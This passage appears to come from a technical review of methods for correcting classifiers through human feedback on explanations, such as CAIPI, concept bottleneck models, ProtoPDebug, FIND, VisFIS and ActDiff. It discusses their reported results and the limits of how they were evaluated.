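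The table shows some of the results. Overlap is the *Dice score*, which is twice the area that the network's map and the person share, divided by the sum of their areas. The last column is the share of the map's total value that falls on the background. Grad-CAM produced the maps for the corrected networks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with person | Share on background |
|---|---|---|---|
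| Labels only | 74.58 | 0.316 | 0.74 |
| CAIPI, uncertain photographs, 1 copy | 75.42 | 0.343 | 0.70 |
| CAIPI, confident photographs, 5 copies | 66.10 | 0.502 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty, confident photographs | 71.12 | 0.328 | 0.67 |
| Both methods, confident photographs, 1 copy | 73.32 | 0.487 | 0.51 |

The corrections moved the maps towards the person but usually lowered accuracy. The version of CAIPI with the best overlap lost more than eight points. Only two of the 22 settings beat ordinary training, and the larger gain was 0.84 points, or about two photographs if the test set had 257, as the paper reports. However, the accuracies for ordinary training and for all versions of CAIPI correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118. If the test set had 118 photographs, the gain was one photograph.

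Satriani and colleagues also report that the errors became more balanced between women and men. Women accounted for 53.8 per cent of the mistakes before correction and 52.0 per cent after CAIPI with confident photographs and five copies. But that network made a third more mistakes overall. Its error rate rose for both women and men, and the balance improved because mistakes increased more among men.

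Photographs with confident predictions generally gave better maps than those with uncertain predictions, the opposite of what one would expect from active learning. This makes sense, since a network is most likely to be right for the wrong reasons when its prediction is confident and correct. With CAIPI, though, accuracy was higher with the uncertain photographs at every number of copies.

The outlines included clothing, so the network could still use stereotypes about dress. The study also didn't test the corrected networks on images with misleading backgrounds, which would have shown whether they relied less on scenery.

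*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) also reports better maps without better predictions. Despite the paper's title, the researchers simulated the doctors' corrections with masks from a public dataset. Adding the masks to training raised the intersection over union between the network's maps and the masks from 0.10 to 0.127. The share of lesions the network recognised, averaged across lesion types, stayed at 0.70. Training on the masks alone raised the overlap to 0.18 but lowered that share to 0.66.

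### Interfaces that need less effort

Drawing an accurate outline is slow, so *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses clicks instead. The interface shows a photograph with the network's Grad-CAM map, which the program has already divided into small areas. The user left-clicks places the network should use and right-clicks to reject a whole area. The loss includes the distance between the map's centre of mass and the left-clicked places, and the sum of the map's values in the rejected areas.

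The program also chooses which images to show, picking those whose maps are typical of the whole collection so that each correction addresses a common mistake. Sixteen people with some experience of machine learning corrected a network that classified aeroplanes and boats, which nearly always appear with sky or water. They spent 45 minutes on each of four versions of the task. The network's accuracy before any corrections was 81.14 per cent.

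| Version | Time per image (seconds) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, random images | 8.66 | 82.04 |
| Clicks, random images | 6.68 | 82.17 |
| Outlines, chosen images | 7.32 | 83.08 |
| Clicks, chosen images | 5.31 | 84.29 |

Clicking saved about two seconds per image. Choosing the images saved a little over one second, probably because the chosen images tended to show similar mistakes. It also improved accuracy more than clicking did. The corrections came from real people, but the study had no network that received the same extra training without corrections, so part of the improvement may have come from the training itself.

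Another test by He and colleagues raises doubts about whether such corrections remove a shortcut. Their network recognised lipstick partly from make-up around the eyes. After the researchers corrected it with their own interface, accuracy rose from 82.20 to 83.73 per cent on all the test faces, but only from 73.04 to 73.36 per cent on faces without heavy make-up, where the shortcut was not available. Most of the gain was therefore on faces where the network could still use the shortcut.

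DeepFuse, the interface presented in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, automates more of the search for mistakes. An object detector lists the types of object highlighted in the network's maps, and the user marks which are relevant. For a gender classifier, she might accept "person" and reject "bicycle". DeepFuse then sorts the images into reasonable and unreasonable cases and suggests a better outline for each unreasonable one. She can confirm or redraw the outline, and the program fine-tunes the network on the result.

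Twelve people, most of them experienced in building deep networks, used DeepFuse to correct a gender classifier. The researchers had added a green star to a third of the training photographs of men. In the validation and test photographs, every woman had a star and no man did. Participants spent about 25 minutes on average making corrections. The network's test accuracy was 47.6 per cent at first, 79.0 per cent after fine-tuning without corrections, and 82.95 per cent on average after fine-tuning with them.

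Fine-tuning alone thus accounted for 31 of the 35 points gained. The experiment also doesn't show what the networks learned. The participants had corrected maps for the validation photographs, and a network fine-tuned on those photographs could do well on the test by learning that a star means "woman". The corrected networks' maps overlapped more with the person, with an average intersection over union of 0.39 compared with 0.26 after fine-tuning without corrections, but training directly rewarded this overlap. Test photographs with stars on both men and women would have shown whether the networks relied on the star.

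### What the loop can miss

A model that has seen few examples gives poor explanations. Teso and Kersting warn that these can be "arbitrarily bad" and draw a person's attention to irrelevant details, so they suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds. The problem should be smaller when the loop starts from a trained network, as in the work of He's group and in DeepFuse.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that people have to be aware of a shortcut before they can do anything about it. If a shortcut affects 1 per cent of images and a person checks 100 at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that she won't see any affected images. Even if she sees one, she can correct the shortcut only if the explanation highlights it and she recognises it as wrong.

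Before designing DeepFuse, its developers interviewed five professional engineers about this kind of checking. The engineers described it as exhausting and had no way to know whether they had found every important fault. One worked on a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only a few major ones. Another said there was no way to tell whether an odd map showed a real pattern or just noise.

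Summaries can reduce the number of explanations a person has to review. Schramowski's team grouped the maps of all the test images so that the expert could review a few common patterns instead of hundreds of separate maps. DeepFuse's list of objects has a similar purpose, but its detector recognises only 80 types of object, which don't include green stars or metal tokens. All the participants noticed the stars in other ways.

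Removing a shortcut can also lead a model to rely on a different one. In Teso and Kersting's experiment with the five-by-five pictures, which either of two rules could classify, simulated corrections pushed one type of model towards whichever rule the researchers chose. That was the aim of the experiment, but if both rules had been shortcuts, the model would have exchanged one for the other. Another type of model hardly responded to the corrections because its design let it use both rules at once.

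The same thing can happen on real images. When Friedrich's group penalised coloured patches in skin photographs, the network's maps moved to the dark corners. In principle, the person can reject the new explanation in the next round, but most of the experiments did not test this. The plant physiologist's rule went into training once, DeepFuse's participants made one round of corrections, and Satriani's group repeated the loop with the same masks every time.

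## Correcting concepts and internal features instead of image regions

An outline around an object specifies which part of the image a network should use, but not which property of the object. Teso and colleagues point out that if a network's map covers a red sports car, its answer may depend on the presence of a car, the type of car or the colour. A person who wants the network to use the shape and ignore the colour would mark the same pixels as someone who wants the opposite.

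Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, use coloured digits like those of Rieger's group, where colour revealed the answer only in training, to show the problem. A simple network classified all the training digits correctly but only 23 per cent of the test digits. For example, it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, so a person checking it would have found nothing to correct.

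### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* has an internal value for each of a set of concepts that people have named in advance. One part of the network, the concept predictor, estimates these values from the image. The other part, the label predictor, sees only the estimates and works out the answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to one unit per concept and training on

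$$L = L_{\text{task}}\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\sum_j L_j\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr)$$

where g is the concept predictor, f the label predictor, y the correct label and c the concept values that people supplied for the training image x. They also trained the two parts independently, with f learning from the supplied values instead of g's estimates.

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Suppose the label predictor calculated the grade as 0.8 times the narrowing plus 0.6 times the bone spurs. If the model rates narrowing at 1 and spurs at 2, the grade is 2.0. If a radiologist then sees that the apparent spurs are an image artefact and changes their value to 0, the grade drops to 0.8.

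In the experiment, a simulated user supplied the true concept values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the error (the root mean square difference from the true grade) from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, it did worse than the ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9 per cent of photographs against 17.5 per cent. Corrections helped there too, but a large gain required several. The simulated user never made a mistake, and all birds of a species had the same attribute labels.

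Concept labels can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 48.2 per cent for the jointly trained bottleneck model. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept predictor was trained on examples of it against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues caution that this benefit depends on the concepts and on how the test data differ from the training data.

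### Reusing a correction

When the radiologist changes the value for bone spurs, she corrects only that prediction. The weights stay the same, so the model will make the same mistake on the next X-ray with a similar artefact. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to the model. For each correction, the memory stores the new concept values and the network's internal encoding of the image. If the encoding of a new image is close enough to a stored one, the model applies the same correction.

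They set the distance limit as wide as possible without letting reused corrections reduce accuracy on the training data. They filled the memory with simulated corrections of validation images. The table shows accuracy on altered versions of the bird photographs and on two tasks of deciding whether a digit is odd or even. For one digit task, they removed 95 per cent of the nines from the training data, and the other had a colour shortcut.

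| Test | Original model (%) | With memory (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, few nines | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits, colour shortcut | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

On the bird photographs where the program reused a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by 4.3 points, so the program must have reused corrections on only about one photograph in 20. The memory beat fine-tuning when the mistakes were concentrated on one digit, but did much worse against the colour shortcut, probably because it repairs only close matches to known mistakes and leaves the network relying on colour.

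### A rule against using grey

Stammer and colleagues use explanatory interactive learning, adding concept corrections to the training loss. Their network first turns a picture into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. A second module classifies the picture from the table, and an attribution method scores how much each cell mattered. A person can then reject "grey" as a reason, and the loss penalises the module for using the corresponding column, a rule that can cover every picture in the collection.

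They tested this on CLEVR-Hans, which consists of computer-generated scenes. Pictures in one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always grey in training but randomly coloured in the test pictures. Outlining the relevant objects had barely helped an ordinary image network on the three-class version of this task. Correcting the table-based network with the full rule for every class raised test accuracy from 81.7 to 91.3 per cent with three classes, and from 91.0 to 95.0 per cent with seven. However, the simulated user had in effect told the network how to solve the task.

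The single rule against grey is closer to what a person might notice and say. It raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. The classes were of equal size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 per cent. Results varied by several points between runs, so the size of this side effect is uncertain.

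The method also depends on an accurate table of objects and their properties. The module that produced the table had already learned to recognise these from labelled scenes of the same kind. With the true properties in place of the module's output, the corrected network was almost always right.

### Telling a network which prototypes to forget

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for people to correct concepts that a network has learned on its own. A *part-prototype network* learns a few small image parts, such as a bird's head, as prototypes for each class, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts match these prototypes. If the network has learned a shortcut, it appears as a prototype, such as a patch of sky.

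In each round of their method, ProtoPDebug, a person sees every prototype with the training images that match it best, and marks it as one to forget or, optionally, one to keep. The program cuts out the rejected part and fine-tunes the network with an added penalty:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;q\in F_y}\;\ln\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

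Here v is the number of classes, P_y contains the prototypes of class y, and F_y contains the parts that the person has rejected for that class. The logarithm measures similarity. If ε is 0.0001, it equals 9.2 for a prototype identical to a rejected part and 0.7 for one at a distance of 1, so gradient descent pushes prototypes away from rejected parts. The penalty for these parts still applies in later rounds, which discourages the network from learning the same shortcut again.

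In one test, the researchers added coloured squares to the training images of three out of five bird species. Rejecting one example of each square was enough for the network to perform as well as one trained without squares. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels, did not perform as well even with masks for every training image.

A second test used natural backgrounds and five species chosen because their backgrounds misled the network. The average *F1 score*, which combines the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. After the first corrections, the network replaced some tree branches with another false cue, a chain. The person rejected the chain in the next round, and by the third round all the prototypes were acceptable. A person who repeats the corrections can therefore catch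 a new false cue, at least when there are only ten prototypes to inspect.

On chest X-rays from hospitals not represented in training, corrections raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative X-rays, so if the score refers to the positive class, 0.54 is only slightly above the 0.51 that calling every X-ray positive would have given.

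### Switching off features of a text classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, applied a similar idea to text. Their classifiers turned each document into 30 numbers, or features, and a last layer calculated the class probabilities from these. For each feature, the program made a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it most. Ten crowd workers then chose the class that the cloud suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the classifier used the feature, the program switched it off:

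$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f + b\bigr)$$

W and b are the weights of the last layer, and f contains the features. Q starts as a table of ones, and setting a column to zero disconnects the corresponding feature. The program then fine-tunes the last layer on the original data so that the remaining features can compensate for the disconnected ones.

One classifier, trained to tell Christian from atheist posts in an online discussion archive, had learned to treat people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, as signs of atheism. The workers' answers switched off an average of 14 features. The F1 score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same archive but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, where the names did not help.

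Another classifier used biographies to distinguish surgeons from nurses, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off 11 features reduced a measure of the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. Some remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which combine gender and occupation. When one annotator removed every feature with prominent gendered phrases, the gaps narrowed further, and F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

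The crowd's answers made gender bias worse in a classifier for abusive language. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers had reasonably judged these relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every feature involving gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 by 4 per cent on one dataset and 1 per cent on another. So the instructions given to annotators mattered as much as their ability to read the word clouds.

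In their survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) note that FIND worked better on obvious faults than on subtle ones, such as features that suit clothing reviews but not music reviews. Larger networks also require more work. BERT, for example, has 768 features before its last layer, so the FIND paper suggests that people switch off whole attention heads instead.

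### Removing directions during fine-tuning

In a language model, a concept rarely has a unit of its own. It may instead correspond to a *direction*, a particular combination of many internal values. Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025 to remove unwanted directions while a model trains. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as ablating labelled concept directions from the *residual stream*, the running list of values that each layer reads and adds to. If h is this list and v is a direction of length 1, removing the direction gives

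$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model keeps everything it represents in directions at right angles to v.

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model to tell surgeons from nurses, and most of the surgeons in their data are men. If they remove a direction for gender during fine-tuning, the model can no longer lower its loss by using that direction and has to fit the labels with other evidence. Concept ablation is meant to stop the model from learning to depend on unwanted features, whereas FIND switches features off after a classifier has learned to use them. A person or program still has to find the direction and decide that it is unwanted.

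Removing a direction can also destroy useful information that lies along it. The method in the 2026 paper therefore acts on the weight updates and leaves the concept available in the model's activations. It finds the direction without labels, by analysing how fine-tuning changes the weights. This saves annotation work but removes the step where a person could say that a correlation is legitimate, as with asthma and pneumonia risk.

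### Leakage, missing concepts and wrong names

A concept score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a bird model gives "black wing" a score of 0.99 for one species and 0.91 for another. Both scores correctly indicate a black wing, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) studies this problem, called *concept leakage*. If a person sets both scores to 1, the extra information is lost and the prediction may get worse. Koh and colleagues saw a related failure on the knee X-rays when they gave the concept loss little weight. The model's values no longer matched the concepts well, and replacing them with the true ones slightly increased the error.

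Independent training is one defence, because a label predictor trained only on the true concept values cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the estimates. On the bird data, this raised the error from 19.9 to 24.0 per cent. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes another defence. An ordinary bottleneck model must predict each concept from a corresponding internal value, but that value can also contain other information. The "minimal" version must also predict the internal value from the concept, so training penalises extra information.

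The concept predictor may also use the wrong evidence. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used attribution methods in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a network could recognise a crow by its head and infer that its wings are black.

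*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, lists the need for concept labels among the main limitations of bottleneck models. It describes a way to avoid this need by representing concept words with CLIP, a model that links images and text. Concept labels can reduce the amount of data needed, though. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data, and a doctor who is already grading an X-ray can add concept values with little extra effort. ProtoPDebug and FIND need no concept labels in advance, because people judge what the network has already learned.

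If the list of concepts lacks one that the task needs, developers can also give the label predictor the image as a direct input. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept then has less effect on the prediction. A radiologist may set "bone spurs" to zero, but the direct connection can still respond to them.

Names given to internal features can also be wrong or incomplete. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image generator still drew dogs after the researchers switched off all 14 units identified with "dog". Switching off 23 "Van Gogh" units removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts.

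A basic check is to compare the effect of removing a concept's direction with that of removing random directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) did this for 472 pairings of a concept with a language model. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by an average of 66.3 per cent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This shows that removing just any direction would not do the same, but the concept's direction may also carry other concepts.

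Developers can try to prevent such overlap by giving a concept its own place from the start. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) reserves one internal dimension for a concept during training and pushes everything else away from it. In a small model that reproduced colours, deleting the dimension for red raised the error on red from 0 to 0.343, about what random output would give. The more closely another colour resembled red, the more its error rose.

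## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model

Suppose the pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and its attribution map highlights the token. The map is faithful but not plausible. A radiologist's corrections should produce a network that uses the lungs and a map that shows this. But a loss computed from the map would be just as low if the map highlighted the lungs while the network kept using the token. The map would then be plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist would lose her only sign of the problem.

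Better accuracy doesn't show that the network learned what the person marked either. The extra loss term may help in ways that don't depend on the marks. Researchers can check this by replacing the human marks with wrong ones. If the network improves just as much, the content of the marks was not the reason.

### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this check on HINT, which trains a network for visual question answering to rank the regions of a picture as people do. They used the second version of VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ between training and test, whereas in the standard dataset they are similar. They fine-tuned one copy of a trained network with the human importance scores and another with inverted scores, so that a region people had scored 0.9 counted as 0.1. For two more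 copies they drew the scores at random, either once or again for every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | VQA-CP, test (%) | VQA-CP, training (%) | Standard dataset, validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted regions | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
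| HINT, new random regions each pass | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Penalty without human input | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

Training on inverted or random regions gave practically the same gain on the test questions as training on human ones. The networks trained on human and inverted regions were both right or both wrong on 89.7 per cent of the questions. A related method, Self-Critical Reasoning, showed the same pattern, scoring 49.1 per cent with regions taken from people's written explanations and between 49.1 and 49.2 per cent with inverted or random ones.

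Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularisation*, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" was a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions, but less common in the test questions. A network trained to answer "no" without using the picture would do badly on the test, and anything that weakened this tendency would help. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent with human regions and to 67.2 per cent with inverted ones. Accuracy barely changed on open questions, which make up most of the rest. All the versions of HINT also lost at least ten points on the training questions and did worse than the original network on the standard dataset, where the tendency to answer "no" is still useful.

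To test this account, the researchers replaced HINT with a penalty that involves no regions at all:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

P contains the network's score for every possible answer, A contains the correct scores, and BCE is the cross-entropy loss applied to each answer separately. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Fine-tuning with this loss on 1 per cent of the training data gave 48.9 per cent accuracy, slightly more than HINT achieved with human regions.

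The penalty produces a large gain on this test without human input, but why it works is less clear. Suppose "no" is right for 80 per cent of some type of training question, and the network ignores the picture. Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores are 0.8 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes". With λ at 1 they are 0.4 and 0.1, so "no" still scores higher. A network that fitted this loss perfectly would therefore give the same answers as before. The gain has to come from what happens during fine-tuning, which the researchers stopped after eight passes. Their hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that the network forgets its biases in the process.

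Training on human regions had some effect on what the networks used. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivity and people's maps was 0.10 after this training, compared with 0.01 for the original network and about zero after training on inverted regions. But the agreement was still poor. The most influential region was among the three that people considered most relevant for only 29.76 per cent of HINT's correct answers.

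Equal totals can also include small differences between types of question. With Self-Critical Reasoning, human regions gave 48.0 per cent on open questions and random ones 45.1, while random regions did better on yes-or-no questions, 74.7 against 70.3. Simply unlearning a habit can do less to improve results on open questions, so the human regions may have helped there.

### Four ways to use the same marks

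A failure of HINT does not mean that human marks are useless, since the method may have made poor use of them. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a loss that uses the marks in four ways. The name stands for Visual Feature Importance Supervision. An object detector first divides the picture into boxes, and the annotation e marks each box as important or unimportant. Let x_e be the picture with only the important boxes left and x_u the picture with only the unimportant ones. The network's own attribution map, computed from input gradients, is ẽ, and ẽ_u is the part of it on the unimportant boxes. The four objectives are

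$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\bigl(f(x_e),\,y\bigr) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{unc}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(U\,\|\,f(x_u)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \tilde{e}_u\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{align}} = 1-\cos(e,\tilde{e})$$

where CE is cross-entropy, y is the correct answer and U gives every possible answer the same probability.

For the question about the colour of the bananas at a market stall, *sufficiency* trains the network to answer "green" when it is given only the bananas. *Uncertainty* trains it to give every answer equal probability when the bananas are missing. *Invariance* penalises any attribution on the stall, much as the right-for-the-right-reasons loss does. *Alignment* rewards an attribution map with the same pattern as the human one, using cosine similarity, which ignores differences in overall magnitude. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the network's inputs during training,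 while invariance and alignment act only on its attribution map.

Ying and colleagues tested the combined loss on three collections and rearranged each to create a shifted test like VQA-CP's. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. In GQA, the relevant boxes come from scene descriptions and the program that generated each question. Only VQA-HAT uses maps of where people looked, which Das and colleagues collected. The researchers left yes-or-no and number questions, where gains are easiest to achieve, out of the VQA-HAT figures. The table shows accuracy on the shifted tests.

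| Training | CLEVR-XAI (%) | GQA (%) | VQA-HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Labels, with random boxes hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

With random annotations, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone in all three datasets, so it depends on what the annotations contain. HINT's loss, by contrast, made little difference on these tests or made results worse.

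The comparison with random marks overstates the value of the annotations, though, because the researchers chose the random marks once and kept them throughout training. If the marks hide the bananas every time, sufficiency trains the network to answer "green" without seeing them, which encourages guessing from the question. Hiding different random boxes each time is a fairer comparison because it gives similar extra practice without teaching any particular mistake. Compared with that, VisFIS scored 4.7 points higher on CLEVR-XAI and 1.9 points higher on VQA-HAT, the collection whose marks came from people.

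The size of the gain also depends on how the data are split. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat training on labels alone by 7.0 points in the main experiment, but by 2.4 to 3.4 points when Ying and colleagues split the questions in three other ways. With LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, the gain was 1.1 points.

They also randomised the marks for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI, leaving the other three correct. Accuracy fell from 43.78 to 36.70 per cent with random sufficiency marks, which removed the entire gain. It fell to 39.58 with random alignment marks and to 41.87 with random uncertainty marks, but rose slightly to 44.20 with random invariance marks. The invariance term, which is the closest to the gradient penalties, therefore worked just as well when it penalised arbitrary boxes, at least in combination with the other terms.

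### Plausible maps and faithful maps

VisFIS does not seem to work by making explanations more like people's, since its maps became less plausible on average. On CLEVR-XAI, their rank correlation with the annotations fell from 0.29 to 0.23, while accuracy on the shifted test rose by seven points. Training with alignment alone raised the correlation to 0.37 but improved accuracy less.

Ying and colleagues looked for the reason in about 4 million predictions. They measured the faithfulness of each explanation by keeping only the boxes it ranked highest, or removing them, and recording how the network's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, accuracy rose with plausibility. The network was right about 90 per cent of the time when the map matched the annotation best, and about 12.5 per cent when it matched worst. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility and accuracy were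 essentially unrelated.

This may be because a faithful map shows what the network used, so its agreement with the annotation indicates whether the network used the right evidence. An unfaithful map can agree or disagree with the annotation for reasons unrelated to the answer. The analysis is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and some pictures may be easy both to answer and to explain.

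They also tried to use networks' behaviour on ordinary test questions to predict their accuracy under the shift. Accuracy on the ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test. They then added measures of how well each network answered from the important boxes alone, how uncertain it was without them, and how little it reacted to changes elsewhere, but the correlation was no higher, at 0.852. A network can pass all of these checks on familiar data without doing any better under a shift, so the checks can't replace a shifted test.

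Shifted tests also have weaknesses. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examined four of them, including VQA-CP and a rearranged version of VQA-HAT, and recorded for each question whether the network had relied on the relevant part of the picture. Networks answered between 28 and 40 per cent of the questions correctly without relying on it. On VQA-CP, the type of network that Shrestha's group had used answered 36.15 per cent of questions correctly without relying on the relevant part and only 14.16 per cent correctly while relying on it. Rearranging the common answers removes one shortcut, but others still work, so a higher score on such a test doesn't establish that a network has started to use the relevant part of the picture.

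### Chest X-rays with a misleading camera view

Medical images offer a more direct test, because the researcher can link a disease to a feature of the recording and then reverse the link. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues' *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021) used X-rays on which experts had boxed signs of pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. In the training set, 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set 90 per cent came from the other. A network that learned to recognise the view would rank the test images in roughly the wrong order.

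Besides GradMask and the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, both of which penalise gradients outside the marked region, they tested three methods that change what the network sees. The simplest, *masked training*, shuffles the pixels outside the experts' boxes and trains only on these altered images. Their own method, *ActDiff* (for activation difference), passes each image through the network twice, once whole and once with the outside pixels shuffled. It adds a term to the loss:

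$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

where o(x) is the list of values in a late layer. The term is small when the network represents the whole image in the same way as the marked part alone, so training discourages it from encoding anything about the rest. The third method, *adversarial training*, has the same aim but uses a second network. This second network tries to tell from the internal values whether the image was whole or masked, and the classifier learns to make that impossible.

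The maps in the table come from *integrated gradients*, an attribution method that adds up the gradients at many points on the way from a blank image to the real one. Overlap is the intersection over union between the maps and the experts' boxes. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | AUC, view linked to disease | Overlap, view linked to disease | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
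| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps moved further from the experts' boxes. GradMask improved the maps, especially when the researchers measured them with plain input gradients, where overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Someone choosing between the two networks by their maps would have picked GradMask, even though its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.49, no better than guessing.

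All the overlaps were very low, so the drop from 0.05 to 0.02 means little by itself. The large improvement in the ranking without any improvement in the maps is more telling. Better maps and better accuracy went together in a toy task where the network had to count crosses and a box in the corner revealed the answer, and the relationship disappeared only on the X-rays.

A likely reason is that the shortcut in the toy task was in a specific part of the image, while the camera view affects the shape and brightness of the whole chest, including the parts inside the experts' boxes. No outline can separate such a cue from the evidence, which is one argument for correcting concepts instead of regions. Viviano and colleagues suggest that convolution is another reason. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that learned to recognise something inside the boxes can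 also respond to similar patterns outside them, and the map then highlights those places too.

In a second task, detecting an enlarged heart, the disease was linked to the hospital. The mask was just a circle that hid the edges of the image, where the hospitals' films differed. ActDiff raised the overlap with the circle from 0.33 to 0.58, but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Masked training raised the overlap only to 0.38 but the AUC to 0.77, though with more variation between runs. On this task GradMask improved both, with an overlap of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.74.

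The last column of the table shows that when the view was unrelated to the disease, no method improved on ordinary training, and the three that changed the network's input or internal values clearly did worse. The area around a marked region may contain useful evidence, which is lost when a method suppresses that area. In the hospital task, ActDiff's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63 when there was no link between view and disease. It recovered only when the researchers allowed λ to shrink to 10⁻¹⁶, which in effect switches the method off.

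ActDiff's success also depended on how the researchers chose λ. They had validation images in which the link between view and disease was reversed, so they could see which settings removed the shortcut. In another experiment, the validation images had the same link as the training images, and the researchers set λ to 1 because they had no way to choose it. ActDiff then reached a test AUC of 0.33 on the camera-view task, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. GradMask and masked training still helped on the hospital task. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on data from a different source, which, if available, can be used without knowing the shortcut in advance.

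### Patches, backgrounds and colour tints

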